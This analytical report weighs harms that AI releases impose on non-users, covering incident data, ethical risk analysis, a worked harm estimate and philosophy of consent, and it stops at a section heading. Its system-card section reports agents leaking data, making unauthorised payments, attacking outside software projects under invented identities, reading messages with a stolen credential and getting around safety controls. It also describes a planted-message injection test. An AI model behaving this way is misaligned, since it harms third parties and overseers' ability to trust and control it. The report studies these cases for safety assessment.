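# Weighing harms to non-users when deciding whether an AI system is safe to release

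## Who non-users are and how a release puts them at risk

Releasing an AI system puts people at risk who never chose to use it. When a company runs driverless cars in a residential neighbourhood, its passengers have booked a ride, accepted the company's terms and can take a bus next time. Residents cross the same streets without having booked a ride or accepted any terms. *Dominating Risk Impositions*, a philosophical paper on exposing others to risk, describes how such residents had no part in the decision: companies designed and tested the cars, state authorities approved the testing, and no law or procedure required either to consult people living along the route.

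A user is a person or organisation that chooses to operate an AI system or buys its service. A non-user is anyone the system can affect who did not choose to use it. A bystander is a non-user who is physically near the system, such as a pedestrian beside a driverless car. The release decision is the choice of whether to make a system available, to whom, and on what conditions. It applies to a trial with fifty invited customers as well as to a public launch. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has applied its safeguards. Better brakes and a lower top speed reduce the danger to a pedestrian but do not remove it, and a company that releases the car imposes the remaining risk on pedestrians.

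In this report, a non-user is someone who did not choose to use the system, even if they interact with it. Researchers often draw the line at interaction instead. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) explains that in value-sensitive design, a method of building technology around human values, "indirect stakeholders" are people whom a system can affect without their interacting with it. By that definition, a job applicant who has to answer an employer's AI interviewer is not an indirect stakeholder, because she talks to the system. But she did not choose it, and she may not get the job if she refuses. Her position is closer to the pedestrian's than to the employer's, so this report counts her as a non-user.

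### Five routes from a release to a non-user

Harm can reach people outside a release in at least five ways:

- A user aims the system at someone. A fraudster clones a young man's voice and phones his grandmother for money.
- The system changes a user, who then harms someone. A chatbot keeps agreeing with a man's delusion about his neighbour, and he attacks the neighbour.
- The system acts on an outsider directly. A driverless car hits a pedestrian, or an AI agent (software that carries out tasks by itself) breaks into another organisation's computers.
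- The system's output is about a person who is not there. Face-recognition software picks out the wrong man and the police arrest him.
- The harm spreads to a whole population. Invented news reports become so common that voters stop believing accurate ones.

It is hard to say how often harm takes each route, because the evidence comes from incidents that somebody noticed and reported. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) hand-coded 499 incidents involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) from two public databases. Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not interacted with the system. In 198 of them, a user had set out to do harm, often with a deepfake, a synthetic imitation of a real person. Harms to users and developers came most often from hallucination, where a model presents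 something false as fact.

By contrast, an earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues, which Li and colleagues discuss, used language models to sort 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and found that the vast majority harmed the individual dealing with the system. *AI Harmonics* (2025) also reports the most incidents for users and vulnerable groups. For physical harm, it counts 22 incidents affecting vulnerable groups and 14 affecting users, but a member of a vulnerable group may or may not be a user, so the first figure doesn't show how many incidents harmed non-users.

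Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a real difference between generative AI and older AI. That is plausible, since it is easier to deceive third parties with a voice cloner than with a film recommender. But deepfakes make good news stories, and Li and colleagues accept that the databases may over-represent them. None of these counts can be used as a rate of harm.

Such databases probably undercount two of the routes. They define an incident as a single event, so slow harm to a population is seldom recorded. Coders can also miss harm that passes through a user. In one case, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down. The coders had categories only for human victims and had to imagine the worst case, so they recorded harm to the user.

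A system can work exactly as designed and still harm non-users. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclose, classifies a wrong output that harms the person it concerns as a capability problem. It classifies someone's use of a working system against another person as a human interaction problem, and harm that arises in markets, institutions or the information ecosystem as systemic. Under these rules, the wrongful arrest was a capability problem that more accurate software would have prevented. The fraud against the grandmother was a human interaction problem, and a more accurate voice clone would have made it more convincing.

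A developer that tests only for errors will miss much of the danger to non-users. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that tests of a system's capabilities mostly protect the people who interact with it, and that protecting everyone else also requires tests of what happens when people use it. They doubt that even adding those tests will be enough.

A single harm can also involve more than one route. In several of the 499 incidents, somebody presented false AI-generated material in court. The harm happened only because the system produced false material and a user didn't check it, so a developer could reasonably work on either failure.

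### What sets non-users apart

Users have some protections because they chose to use the product. They can read the terms first and weigh the risk against the benefit they expect. They can flag a wrong answer with the thumbs-down button, and if the product stays bad they can cancel, which the developer will notice.

Non-users have little of this. Nobody asked the grandmother whether voice cloning should be on sale, and she may gain nothing from it. She never joined the service, so she cannot leave it. She signed no terms, so she has no contract with the developer to complain under, though she also hasn't agreed to any limit on what she can claim. The person who gets the call has no feedback button and may not know that software produced the voice. The remaining options are slow and indirect. Li and colleagues give the example of people who object to developers training on copyrighted work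 and have had to go to court over it.

Developers often know that their systems affect non-users. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems, asking each of them mostly about one specific system. Of these, 32% said that their system affected non-users, but only 11% had involved affected non-users in its development. For the general public the figures were 28% and 4%. By comparison, 58% had involved typical end users. Developers who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group. The sample was small and came mostly from a paid survey platform, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between expecting to affect non-users and involving them is wide enough to take seriously.

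Developers are also less likely to hear about harm to non-users. According to Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, the public often fails to report harms from AI and generally has no part in identifying or classifying them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) offers a modest remedy, an incident report form with separate fields for the number of users and the number of non-users affected. An organisation that fills in both fields has to find out how many non-users were affected.

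The same person can be a user at one moment and a non-user the next. The grandmother may use a chatbot in the morning and be the target of someone else's voice cloner in the afternoon. A passenger who gets out of a driverless car becomes a bystander. A release can also leave non-users better off. If driverless cars hit fewer people than human drivers do, pedestrians benefit without ever booking a ride, and an assessment that counted only the harm to them would be lopsided. But the benefit has to be real. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

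### Hansson's three roles

Hansson also devised a method for identifying people's roles when a decision creates risk. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) divides it into three steps.

The analyst first identifies the people concerned and gives each of them one or more roles: risk-exposed, beneficiary or decision-maker. The roles can overlap. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) points out that a passenger in an automated vehicle is exposed to the risk of a crash and also benefits from the journey. A person can have one, two or all three roles, which gives seven possible combinations.

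In the second step, the analyst looks more closely at these combinations and picks out the ethically troubling ones. In the third, deliberation, the analyst weighs risks against benefits for individuals, examines how both are distributed across groups, and considers who holds power and what rights are at stake. These rights include the right not to be exposed to risk, which Hansson defends elsewhere and *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes. The method cannot show whether a risk is large, and Hansson means it to supplement ordinary risk analysis, which deals with how likely and how severe the harms are.

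For the deliberation there is a ready set of questions, from an earlier version of the model that Hansson developed with Hermansson. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, work through all seven:

1. How far do the people exposed to the risk benefit from it?
2. Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair?
3. Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair?
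4. How far do the people who run the risk decide on it?
5. Do they have all the relevant information?
6. Are there people whom nobody can inform or include?
7. Does the decision-maker gain from other people's exposure?

The developer of a voice cloner gains from sales, including any to fraudsters. Nobody can identify the future targets, so the developer can't consult them individually, but it could still talk to groups that represent older people or fraud victims.

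In *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025) applied the method outside AI, to services that bundle blockchain transactions to make them cheaper. They single out two groups as troubling: people who decide and benefit without sharing the risk, and people who bear the risk without benefiting or having a say. In 86% of the 129 projects they examined, operators could change the underlying software instantly, which left customers no time to withdraw their money first. Few recorded incidents matched this danger, but Ishmaev and colleagues gave it high priority because of what customers could lose. Prioritizing dangers by potential loss is useful for release decisions, since a new AI system has no accident record.

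Applied to a typical AI release, the roles look roughly like this:

| Party | Exposed to the risk? | Benefits? | Decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Mostly indirectly, through lawsuits and lost reputation | Yes | Yes, on whether and how to release |
| User | Often | Yes | Partly, on whether and how to use the system |
| Non-user | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Regulator | Little, as an institution | Indirectly, if the release serves the public | Sometimes, where the law lets it block a release or set conditions |

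A developer comes close to deciding on a release and benefiting from it without being exposed to its risks, while a non-user who gains nothing is only exposed. Expert opinion only partly supports this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons. The 272 experts rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how vulnerable different groups are to 24 AI risks and how responsible they are for addressing them. "Affected stakeholders", which includes members of the public and employees subject to AI decisions, had median scores of 4 to 5 for vulnerability on nearly all the risks and 2 to 3 for responsibility on most. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 to 5 for responsibility but typically 3 to 4 for vulnerability, so the experts did not think developers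 were safe from the risks.

They also rated users about as vulnerable as affected stakeholders. This may be partly because Saeri and colleagues measured exposure by how much people interact with AI or depend on it. That would tend to raise the score of heavy users, whereas a pedestrian or a fraud victim can be harmed without using AI at all.

The user's row in the table changes the most from one route of harm to another. A passenger shares the danger of a crash with the people outside the car, though not equally. A fraudster using a voice cloner makes the decision and benefits while someone else takes the loss, a position much like the developer's. When a chatbot feeds a man's delusion and he attacks a neighbour, both are victims. A single table for the whole release would average these cases and describe none of them accurately, so it is better to fill in a separate table for each route.

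*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* raises the question of whether everyone is a stakeholder once a system is open to the public. For a general-purpose chatbot the answer is probably yes, but a row labelled "everyone" doesn't help the person who has to decide. Considering each route to harm separately identifies groups that an assessor can examine, such as people whose photographs are online or residents of the streets where the cars will run. For the next stage, the ethics assurance pattern of 2022 includes a "residual risk matrix", which records the risk each group would still bear after the safeguards are in place.

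## Estimating harm to non-users before release

Knowing who a release could harm doesn't tell a developer how many people it will harm. For that the developer needs a number, even a rough one, and can build it in six steps:

1. List the groups the system can reach, separately for each route to harm.
2. Choose a unit of harm, such as deaths or serious injuries in a year.
3. Estimate how often the system touches a non-user.
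4. Estimate how often such a contact would do harm if nothing stopped it.
5. Subtract the harm that safeguards prevent.
6. Report a range, with the assumptions that move it most.

Most mistakes in the first step are omissions. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that most tools for evaluating AI focus on technical staff. Their own procedure for outside assessors includes interview questions for every kind of stakeholder, including developers, end users and "impacted communities". They tried it on two systems, one of which helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. An assessor who interviewed only the agency's staff would hear from nobody who needs housing. Two trials and six interviews with experts are early evidence at best, but the interview list is easy to copy.

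When estimating harm to non-users, it is better to count the people harmed and state which group they belong to than to count policy violations. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *AGENT-RISK* that insurers, certifiers, courts and the people who approve a deployment all need a stated loss, evidence and uncertainty before an agent acts. In their experiments, the loss has three parts: whether the task failed, whether the agent did harm, and what the run cost. They define harm as a policy violation that the agent actually carried out. Such violations are easy to score but are a poor measure of harm to non-users, because an agent can break a policy without hurting anyone, and a landlord's agent can follow every policy it has and still send an eviction notice to the wrong family.

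A developer can also calculate the expected harm by multiplying the probability of each harm by its size and adding up the results. This requires deciding how many lost homes equal a death. Since readers may disagree about that, the estimate should also show deaths separately.

### A worked example

Imagine an agent that does office work. It answers email, updates records, books appointments and pays invoices. All the figures that follow are invented.

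The agent has 10 million users who each give it 200 tasks a year, for a total of 2 billion. One task in ten involves a non-user, for example when the agent writes to a supplier, changes a patient's record or rejects a job applicant. That makes 200 million contacts with non-users a year. The estimate counts cases of serious harm, meaning death, an injury that needs hospital treatment, or the loss of a home or livelihood. The agent might cause such harm by cancelling a home-care visit that a patient depends on, or by sending a woman's new address to the ex-husband she is hiding from.

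Suppose one contact in 10 million does serious harm. Then:

200 million contacts × 1/10,000,000 = 20 serious harms a year

If one serious harm in ten is a death, 2 of the 20 people die.

The number of contacts with non-users is fairly easy to estimate. A developer can take 1,000 tasks from a pilot and have reviewers mark each one that sends a message to a non-user, changes a record about one, moves someone else's money or enters another organisation's systems. If they mark 100, the true share for the pilot is probably between 8% and 12%. The public may use the agent differently from pilot customers, so the range for the release should be wider. Reviewers should also record how many non-users each task affects, because one email can go to 5,000 people.

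The harm rate is much harder to estimate, because nobody can observe a rate of one in 10 million directly in a pilot. The usual approach is to break it into the rates of less rare events. Suppose the agent makes a dangerous mistake in one contact in 10,000, and safeguards, including the user's own checks, miss one in 100 of those mistakes. Of the mistakes they miss, one in ten seriously hurts somebody, and the rest come to nothing or someone corrects them in time. Multiplying the three rates gives one serious harm in 10 million contacts. Without any safeguards, the same agent would cause 2,000 serious harms a year.

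The estimate therefore depends heavily on the 99%. If the safeguards catch only 95% of dangerous mistakes, five times as many get through. Varying that figure and the share of tasks that touch a non-user gives a range:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that touch a non-user | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 |
| Dangerous mistakes that safeguards miss | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| Serious harms a year | 2 | 20 | 200 |
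| Deaths a year | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |

Even a hundredfold range helps the developer decide what to investigate first. The safeguards account for a factor of 25 and the contacts for a factor of 4.

Multiplying the parts also assumes that safeguards catch the worst mistakes as often as ordinary ones, which they may not. If the same misleading email causes the agent to make a mistake and the monitoring model to miss it, the true rate is higher than the product. A catch rate can also go out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that reused the old model's catch rate would overestimate how often its safeguards catch mistakes.

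Old logs can also lack the detail needed to show what a new safeguard would do. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that takes four actions, the third of which a stricter safeguard would have blocked. If the log records only that the run did harm, nobody can tell whether the harm came before or after the point of the block. In their experiments, leaving out the timing of harm made the highest harm rate they had to allow for up to 2.5 times higher. Some safeguards refuse an action and let the agent try again. For two of these, a log of 7,200 runs was not enough to reach a decision because it contained no refusals. They reached both decisions by rerunning only the blocked runs from a saved state, which took half as many agent calls as a live test.

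The 20 serious harms a year are a gross figure. Human assistants also make mistakes, such as cancelling the wrong appointment. If they would have caused 15 serious harms a year doing the same work, the release adds 5 a year, which is its marginal risk. An assessment should give both the gross and marginal figures, partly because the agent's mistakes may harm different people than human assistants' mistakes would.

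### Why testing cannot confirm the rate

Suppose the developer runs *n* test contacts and sees no serious harm. If each contact independently has probability *p* of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), which equals 0.05 when *np* is about 3, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

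To show that the office agent harms no more than one contact in 10 million, the developer needs about 30 million contacts without a serious harm. If it tests on ordinary tasks, of which only one in ten involves a non-user, it needs about 300 million tasks.

Even then the agent would probably fail the test. If its true rate is exactly one in 10 million, 30 million trials produce three serious harms on average, and the chance of seeing none is 5%. An agent ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time.

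Judging whether each trial did serious harm may cost more than running the trials. At a minute per trial, human review would take about 250 years of full-time work. An automated grader is faster, but if it wrongly flags one harmless trial in 100,000, the developer will have to find three real harms among 300 false alarms. OpenAI already has a small version of this problem. Outside synthetic tests, every alert at the top severity level of its misconduct monitor has been a false alarm.

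The same card reports an actual count of zero, to which the rule applies. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra redo the last turn of each conversation, while another model simulated the tools' responses. No run reached the top severity level, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Three divided by 54,218 is about one in 18,000, so the result is compatible with any rate up to that. At 2 billion tasks a year, that rate would mean about 110,000 events. There is no reason to think the real number is anywhere near that high, but 54,218 tasks are too few to rule it out.

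The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Running the same thousand scenarios 30,000 times each does not give 30 million independent trials. OpenAI's simulation was fairly realistic. A model asked to pick the genuine run from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about use inside the company.

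A live trial would be more realistic, but as Zhao and colleagues point out, it exposes users to the risk it is meant to assess. It also exposes non-users, who can't decline to take part.

### What current evaluations measure

Since testing cannot confirm a very low rate, a developer has to work out what the available tests do show, and about whom. The two largest sets of tests are in OpenAI's card for Astra and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduce the newer versions that both companies released in November.

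The evaluations fall into rough groups according to what counts as a failure:

| Evaluation | What counts as a failure | Whose harm it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests | The model does or writes something that company policy forbids | Nobody's directly; it measures compliance |
| Conversations about self-harm and mental health | The model responds unsafely to someone at risk | The user's |
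| Malicious requests to coding and computer-use agents | The agent helps | Nobody's directly; it measures compliance |
| Replayed coding tasks | The agent does something a reasonable user would strongly object to | Mainly the user's |
| Adversarial office tasks | The agent makes an unauthorised payment, leaks data or sends an unauthorised message | The user's and other people's together |
| Simulated attacks on outside software projects | The agent attacks a project outside its task | Other people's |

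Compliance tests matter to non-users because a model that refuses to write a fraudster's script protects the target. But the score is a share of requests, and estimating the number of victims from it requires knowing how many people make such requests, how many could get the same help elsewhere and how often the fraud works. OpenAI also builds these tests from cases that its earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models did, and that the safety instructions on its own website made such responses less common. These results help compare two releases, but they don't give a harm rate for either.

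The office tasks come closest to the worked example. OpenAI placed Astra in realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but always left a safe way to finish the job. Under the default settings, which include a policy on when to ask the user for approval, 3.0% of Astra's runs ended badly, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rates by type were 4.5% for sending data where it should not go, 4.3% for unauthorised transactions and 1.4% for unauthorised messages to outside parties. OpenAI designed these tasks to cause trouble, so multiplying the rates by 200 million would not give a sound estimate of harm in ordinary use.

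The approval policy lowered Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3% but barely changed its rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. One set of tests can't establish why, but asking the user for approval is a weaker safeguard for a client's medical history than for the user's own money, because the agent doesn't ask the client. An estimate should include a separate figure for the effect of safeguards on each type of harm.

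OpenAI does not separate leaks of the user's own data from leaks of somebody else's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, has the same problem. It reports that "reckless and destructive actions" had fallen substantially, but an agent can destroy its user's files or a stranger's, so a lower total does not by itself show that strangers are safer. Recording who owned the data or files would fix this with little extra work.

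OpenAI ran another test of disclosure on a simulated message board, where planted messages urged the agent to reveal private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none, though Astra engaged with the board in 27% of them.

The clearest test of harm to others came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, to see whether the model would attack unrelated open-source software projects. Everything was simulated. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked such projects in 60 of 499 runs. In some runs it invented identities and made honest contributions first, to win the trust of the project's volunteers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the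 count fell to 2 in 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, so it might behave better towards a real project. But the thirtyfold drop depended on one line in the instructions, which a developer cannot assume every user will include.

Anthropic also tested whether agents could run influence campaigns on their own, which would harm the people they manipulate. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in a range the company associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

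Neither company turns its results into an expected number of people harmed. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour in words, and with this release it raised its rating from "very low" to "low". It also found that the model worked around its safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This rate comes from real use, but it isn't a rate of harm, because most of those workarounds may have hurt nobody.

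### Choosing what to test

Developers won't run 30 million careful trials, so they have to decide where a smaller number will be most useful. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) studied this in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, using 70 airline customer-service scenarios and 824 recorded trials. They scored each scenario's impact as 5 if it involved an irreversible action, 4 or 3 if it involved another change to a booking, and 1 if the agent only looked something up. For each scenario, their method keeps a running estimate of how often it fails, draws a random value that reflects the uncertainty in that estimate, and multiplies the value by the impact score. It then runs the scenario with the highest result, updates that scenario's estimate and repeats.

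With 50 trials, the method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a tester with perfect knowledge would have found. Spreading the trials evenly found 25%. A simpler rule, which ignored impact and mostly ran the scenario with the highest observed failure rate, found about two-thirds. Multiplying that failure rate by the impact score raised the share to 82%. Most of the benefit therefore came from rerunning scenarios that had already failed, and a smaller part from deciding in advance which failures mattered, both of which any developer can do without the statistics.

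The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that failed often. Someone who knew in advance which scenarios would cause failures could have filled all 50 trials with failures of the most serious kind, so the experiment does not show that the method can find failures as rare as one in 10 million. The method also does not measure how common failures are, because it deliberately oversamples dangerous scenarios. A developer that wants a rate has to correct for the oversampling or run a separate random sample.

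The impact score also needs to change to account for non-users. It should depend on who could get hurt as well as on the type of action. A lookup scores 1 because it alters nothing in the database, but if the office agent looks up a woman's address and passes it to her ex-husband, that may do more harm than anything else the agent does.

Better allocation also cannot help with scenarios that nobody wrote. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population testers had in mind and the population a system reaches. A well-known example from medicine is the pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated these devices mostly on light-skinned people. The calibration was sound for that group, but the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as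 often in Black patients as in white patients.

Gaikwad ran a small experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, using harmful requests from a standard benchmark. In English, none of 75 requests produced an unsafe response. In Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog together, 35 of 375 did, or 9.3%. The 3/*n* rule puts the upper bound on the English rate at about 4%, and the experiment relied on machine translation and an automated grader, but the difference between English and the other languages is still unlikely to be due to chance. If the office agent has the same weakness, it will give more help to a fraudster who writes in Yoruba than to one who writes in English, and a developer that tests only in English won't detect the difference.

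Gaikwad proposes that every benchmark should state which languages, jurisdictions and uses it covers and which it leaves out. This takes almost no effort and would let readers judge whether the omissions matter. Filling the gaps takes more effort because it requires people who know the missing settings. Automated attackers search a given list of harms more thoroughly than people do, but they are poor at detecting that the list is incomplete.

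### What incident databases add

Past incidents are one way to find harms that a developer has missed, because they reveal victims and sequences of events nobody had imagined. Developers turn these incidents into tests. OpenAI built one of Astra's evaluations after its own agents got into a real company's systems during testing, and the AI Security Institute based its simulated attacks on recently observed cases. Incidents also help developers estimate severity. If a developer can find 50 cases in which software sent private information to the wrong person, it can see how many ended in a lost job or an assault.

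Incident databases can't supply the rate of harm per contact, because they contain reports of harm but not the number of tasks a system carried out or the number of people it came into contact with. Those figures are in the developer's logs. A system with many reported incidents may therefore be dangerous or just widely used. Twenty serious harms in 200 million contacts would look the same in a database as twenty in 200,000, though the second system is a thousand times more dangerous per contact.

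The numerator is also incomplete. Gaikwad notes that such databases draw mostly on English-language news and so under-record harm to people in remote places and marginalised groups. The developer knows how many contacts took place but seldom hears from the non-users they harmed. Combining the two sources requires guessing what share of harms are reported. If that share is one in four, five reported harms suggest about twenty in total.

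A first month without reports of serious harm is weak evidence that the office agent is safe. If the agent causes 20 serious harms a year, it causes about 1.7 in its first month. If one in ten becomes public, there is about an 85% chance that none are reported that month.

### Signs of a bad estimate

An average can hide people who face a much higher risk. Suppose the office agent's 200 million contacts reach 100 million people and cause 20 serious harms a year. If the harms are spread evenly, each person's individual risk, the chance of harm in that year, is one in 5 million. But if 10 of the 20 harms fall on 50,000 people who depend on home care, each of them has a risk of one in 5,000, a thousand times the average. The collective risk, the expected number of people harmed, is 20 a year either way. Neither the total nor the average shows the higher risk to home-care patients, and a limit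 on individual risk would be useless without a breakdown by group.

It is also a bad sign if everyone who tested the system was a user. Users notice what goes wrong for them, but a debt collector may be happy with an agent that frightens people into paying money they don't owe. OpenAI checks Astra's accuracy on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and a user is unlikely to flag a false statement about a stranger. The severity scale for the replayed coding tasks has a similar limit because it depends on what a reasonable user would object to. In one of the serious cases OpenAI describes, the agent took a secret credential and used it to read workplace messages. The user might object, but so might the colleagues who wrote the messages, and the scale doesn't count their objections.

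Finally, an assessor should compare the groups in the estimate with the groups that someone has tested for. Leaving a group out of the calculation has the same effect on the total as giving it a harm rate of zero. If nobody has tested what the office agent does to patients, tenants or people who write to it in Bengali, the estimate should list them with the harm rate marked "unknown".

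## Whether people who never agreed may be exposed to risk

Suppose the developer of the office agent has done its sums honestly and expects 20 serious harms a year, 2 of them deaths. The agent's users accepted some risk when they signed up. The home-care patients and tenants it deals with on their behalf accepted nothing. According to the consent argument, that is enough to make the release wrong, however low the estimate:

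1. It is wrong to expose someone to a risk of serious harm without that person's agreement.
2. A release exposes non-users to a risk of serious harm.
3. Non-users have not agreed to it.
4. The release therefore wrongs them.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares an AI release to a taxi ride. The taxi reaches a bridge that has begun to lift, and the driver asks the passengers whether to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers refuse. The driver at least asked them, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked few or none of the world's eight billion people about GPT-5, which the company was about to release.

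For most AI releases, it is hard to deny that non-users face some risk and never agreed to it. The dispute is about whether it is wrong to expose people to risk without their agreement.

### Why the rule forbids too much

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the risk of death for everyone in it. If drivers needed the agreement of everyone they put at risk, any resident could stop them from driving. Drivers could also stop their neighbours from heating their houses with coal. Everyone could block everyone else, and the result would be "a society of stalemates". Requiring agreement would also forbid AI systems that hardly anyone objects to, such as spam filters, which will sometimes delete a message on which a stranger's job depends.

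Limiting the rule to serious risks doesn't help much, because driving can kill and so would still be covered. To exempt driving, a defender of the rule has to say how improbable a death must be before consent stops mattering, and no particular figure seems better than one slightly higher or lower.

Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, cites Samuel Scheffler's 1985 essay on consent to risky activity among the works that raise this difficulty. One response keeps part of the rule by treating consent as one of several things that can make a risk permissible. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, while a driver needs a licence and reasonable care. The objection is that this abandons the consent argument and replaces it with nothing definite, since a developer could always claim to have been reasonably careful. The objection is correct about the response as stated so far, but the theories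 below are attempts to specify what else could make a risk permissible.

### Forbid the risk or pay for it

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, pictures a person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. He rejects both forbidding every unauthorised crossing and allowing any crossing as long as the victim receives full compensation, meaning enough to leave them no worse off.

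Allowing any harm as long as the victim is compensated would frighten people. A man who hears that someone slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think that person was lucky. But if a stranger tells the man, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," he will spend the month afraid. Most people who are afraid are never attacked, so nobody compensates them for their fear. Full compensation may also give victims less than they could have negotiated, because someone who had to ask first might have had to offer a share of the gain instead of just enough to cover the loss.

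Forbidding every act that puts people at risk without their agreement is too strict, because sometimes nobody can tell who the victim will be, or finding out would cost more than the activity is worth. In those cases, Nozick is inclined to allow an act that causes no general fear, provided its benefits are great enough and the victims receive compensation. He admits he has no precise test for "great enough".

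AI products differ in how much fear their risks cause. A developer can't identify in advance everyone who will lose an invoice to a faulty office agent, but few people worry about lost invoices, so compensating the victims afterwards may be enough. The future targets of a voice cloner are just as hard to identify, but people who know that a fraudster can imitate their grandson may come to dread the phone. By Nozick's reasoning, that fear harms even those who never get the call.

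The theory is weakest on death, because no payment can fully compensate someone who has died. Nozick suggests that people at risk could sell, while they are alive, the right to any payment due if an accident kills them. Everyone exposed would then gain something in advance, though he concedes that those who die would still not be fully compensated. Paying everyone for the risk itself would be fairer, but working out who owes what to whom would be hugely expensive.

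He also considers a cheaper arrangement from the legal philosopher Charles Fried, in which people accept the normal risks of life from others in return for the freedom to impose similar ones. Nozick objects that children who die from such risks never get to use that freedom. Many non-users are in a similar position. A pedestrian who also drives benefits from being allowed to impose similar risks, but a grandmother who receives a fraudulent call has never exposed the developer to anything comparable.

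None of this settles how small a risk has to be before it stops violating a right. Nozick considers a threshold of expected harm, but a theory in which stealing a penny violates someone's rights can't easily ignore small harms. He allows that something other than probability could determine where the line falls, but says nobody has found it yet. In the 1986 article *Rights and Risk*, McKerlie thinks Nozick's argument can be answered, but Steigleder still counts McKerlie among those who regard the wider problem as insoluble.

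### Whether a risk can violate a right

Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping woman and the chamber is empty. She never finds out. Most people would say he wronged her, though she is no worse off.

Philosophers explain this differently. Claire Finkelstein, whose view Steigleder discusses, treats the risk as a harm in itself, separate from any injury that follows. Stephen Perry disagrees, and imagines workers who breathe a toxin that makes about 25% of them ill. Each worker either has the constitution that makes the toxin dangerous or doesn't. In his view, the 25% describes a group about which we know too little, and a worker who was never going to fall ill isn't harmed. Perry still thinks that imposing the risk can infringe a right, because people have an interest in not being endangered as well as in not being hurt. John Oberdiek also denies that risks are harms. His explanation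 is that they take away safe options, much as hidden traps in a field make people less free to walk there even if nobody steps on one.

A right against being put at risk would not necessarily rule out driving. Judith Thomson distinguishes between infringing a right, which is sometimes justified, and violating it, which is not. Someone who takes a stranger's boat to rescue a drowning man infringes the owner's right without violating it, and a careful driver might likewise infringe pedestrians' right against risk without violating it. Thomson was more willing to recognise a right against high risks than against all risks. David McCarthy defends the broader right and accepts that infringing it is often permissible.

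The objection is that a right which every driver constantly infringes makes little difference, because if weighing the reasons decides each case, we could weigh them without mentioning rights. But someone who infringes a right still has duties to the person who holds it. The rescuer, for example, should return the boat and pay for any damage. Hansson similarly says that a good enough reason overrides the right against risk without cancelling it. A developer with a sound reason to release the office agent would still owe home-care patients better safeguards as they become available, and an explanation when something goes wrong.

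Steigleder adds that people have a right, within limits, to act in ways that endanger others, as well as a right not to face risks of significant harm without sufficient reason. He therefore distinguishes risks that would damage people's freedom if generally prohibited from risks that would damage their well-being if generally permitted. Banning ordinary driving would badly restrict how people live. Keeping one version of an office agent off the market would restrict its developer much less, so the developer should probably have to give a positive reason for exposing non-users to risk, beyond its freedom to do business.

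### A fair system of risks

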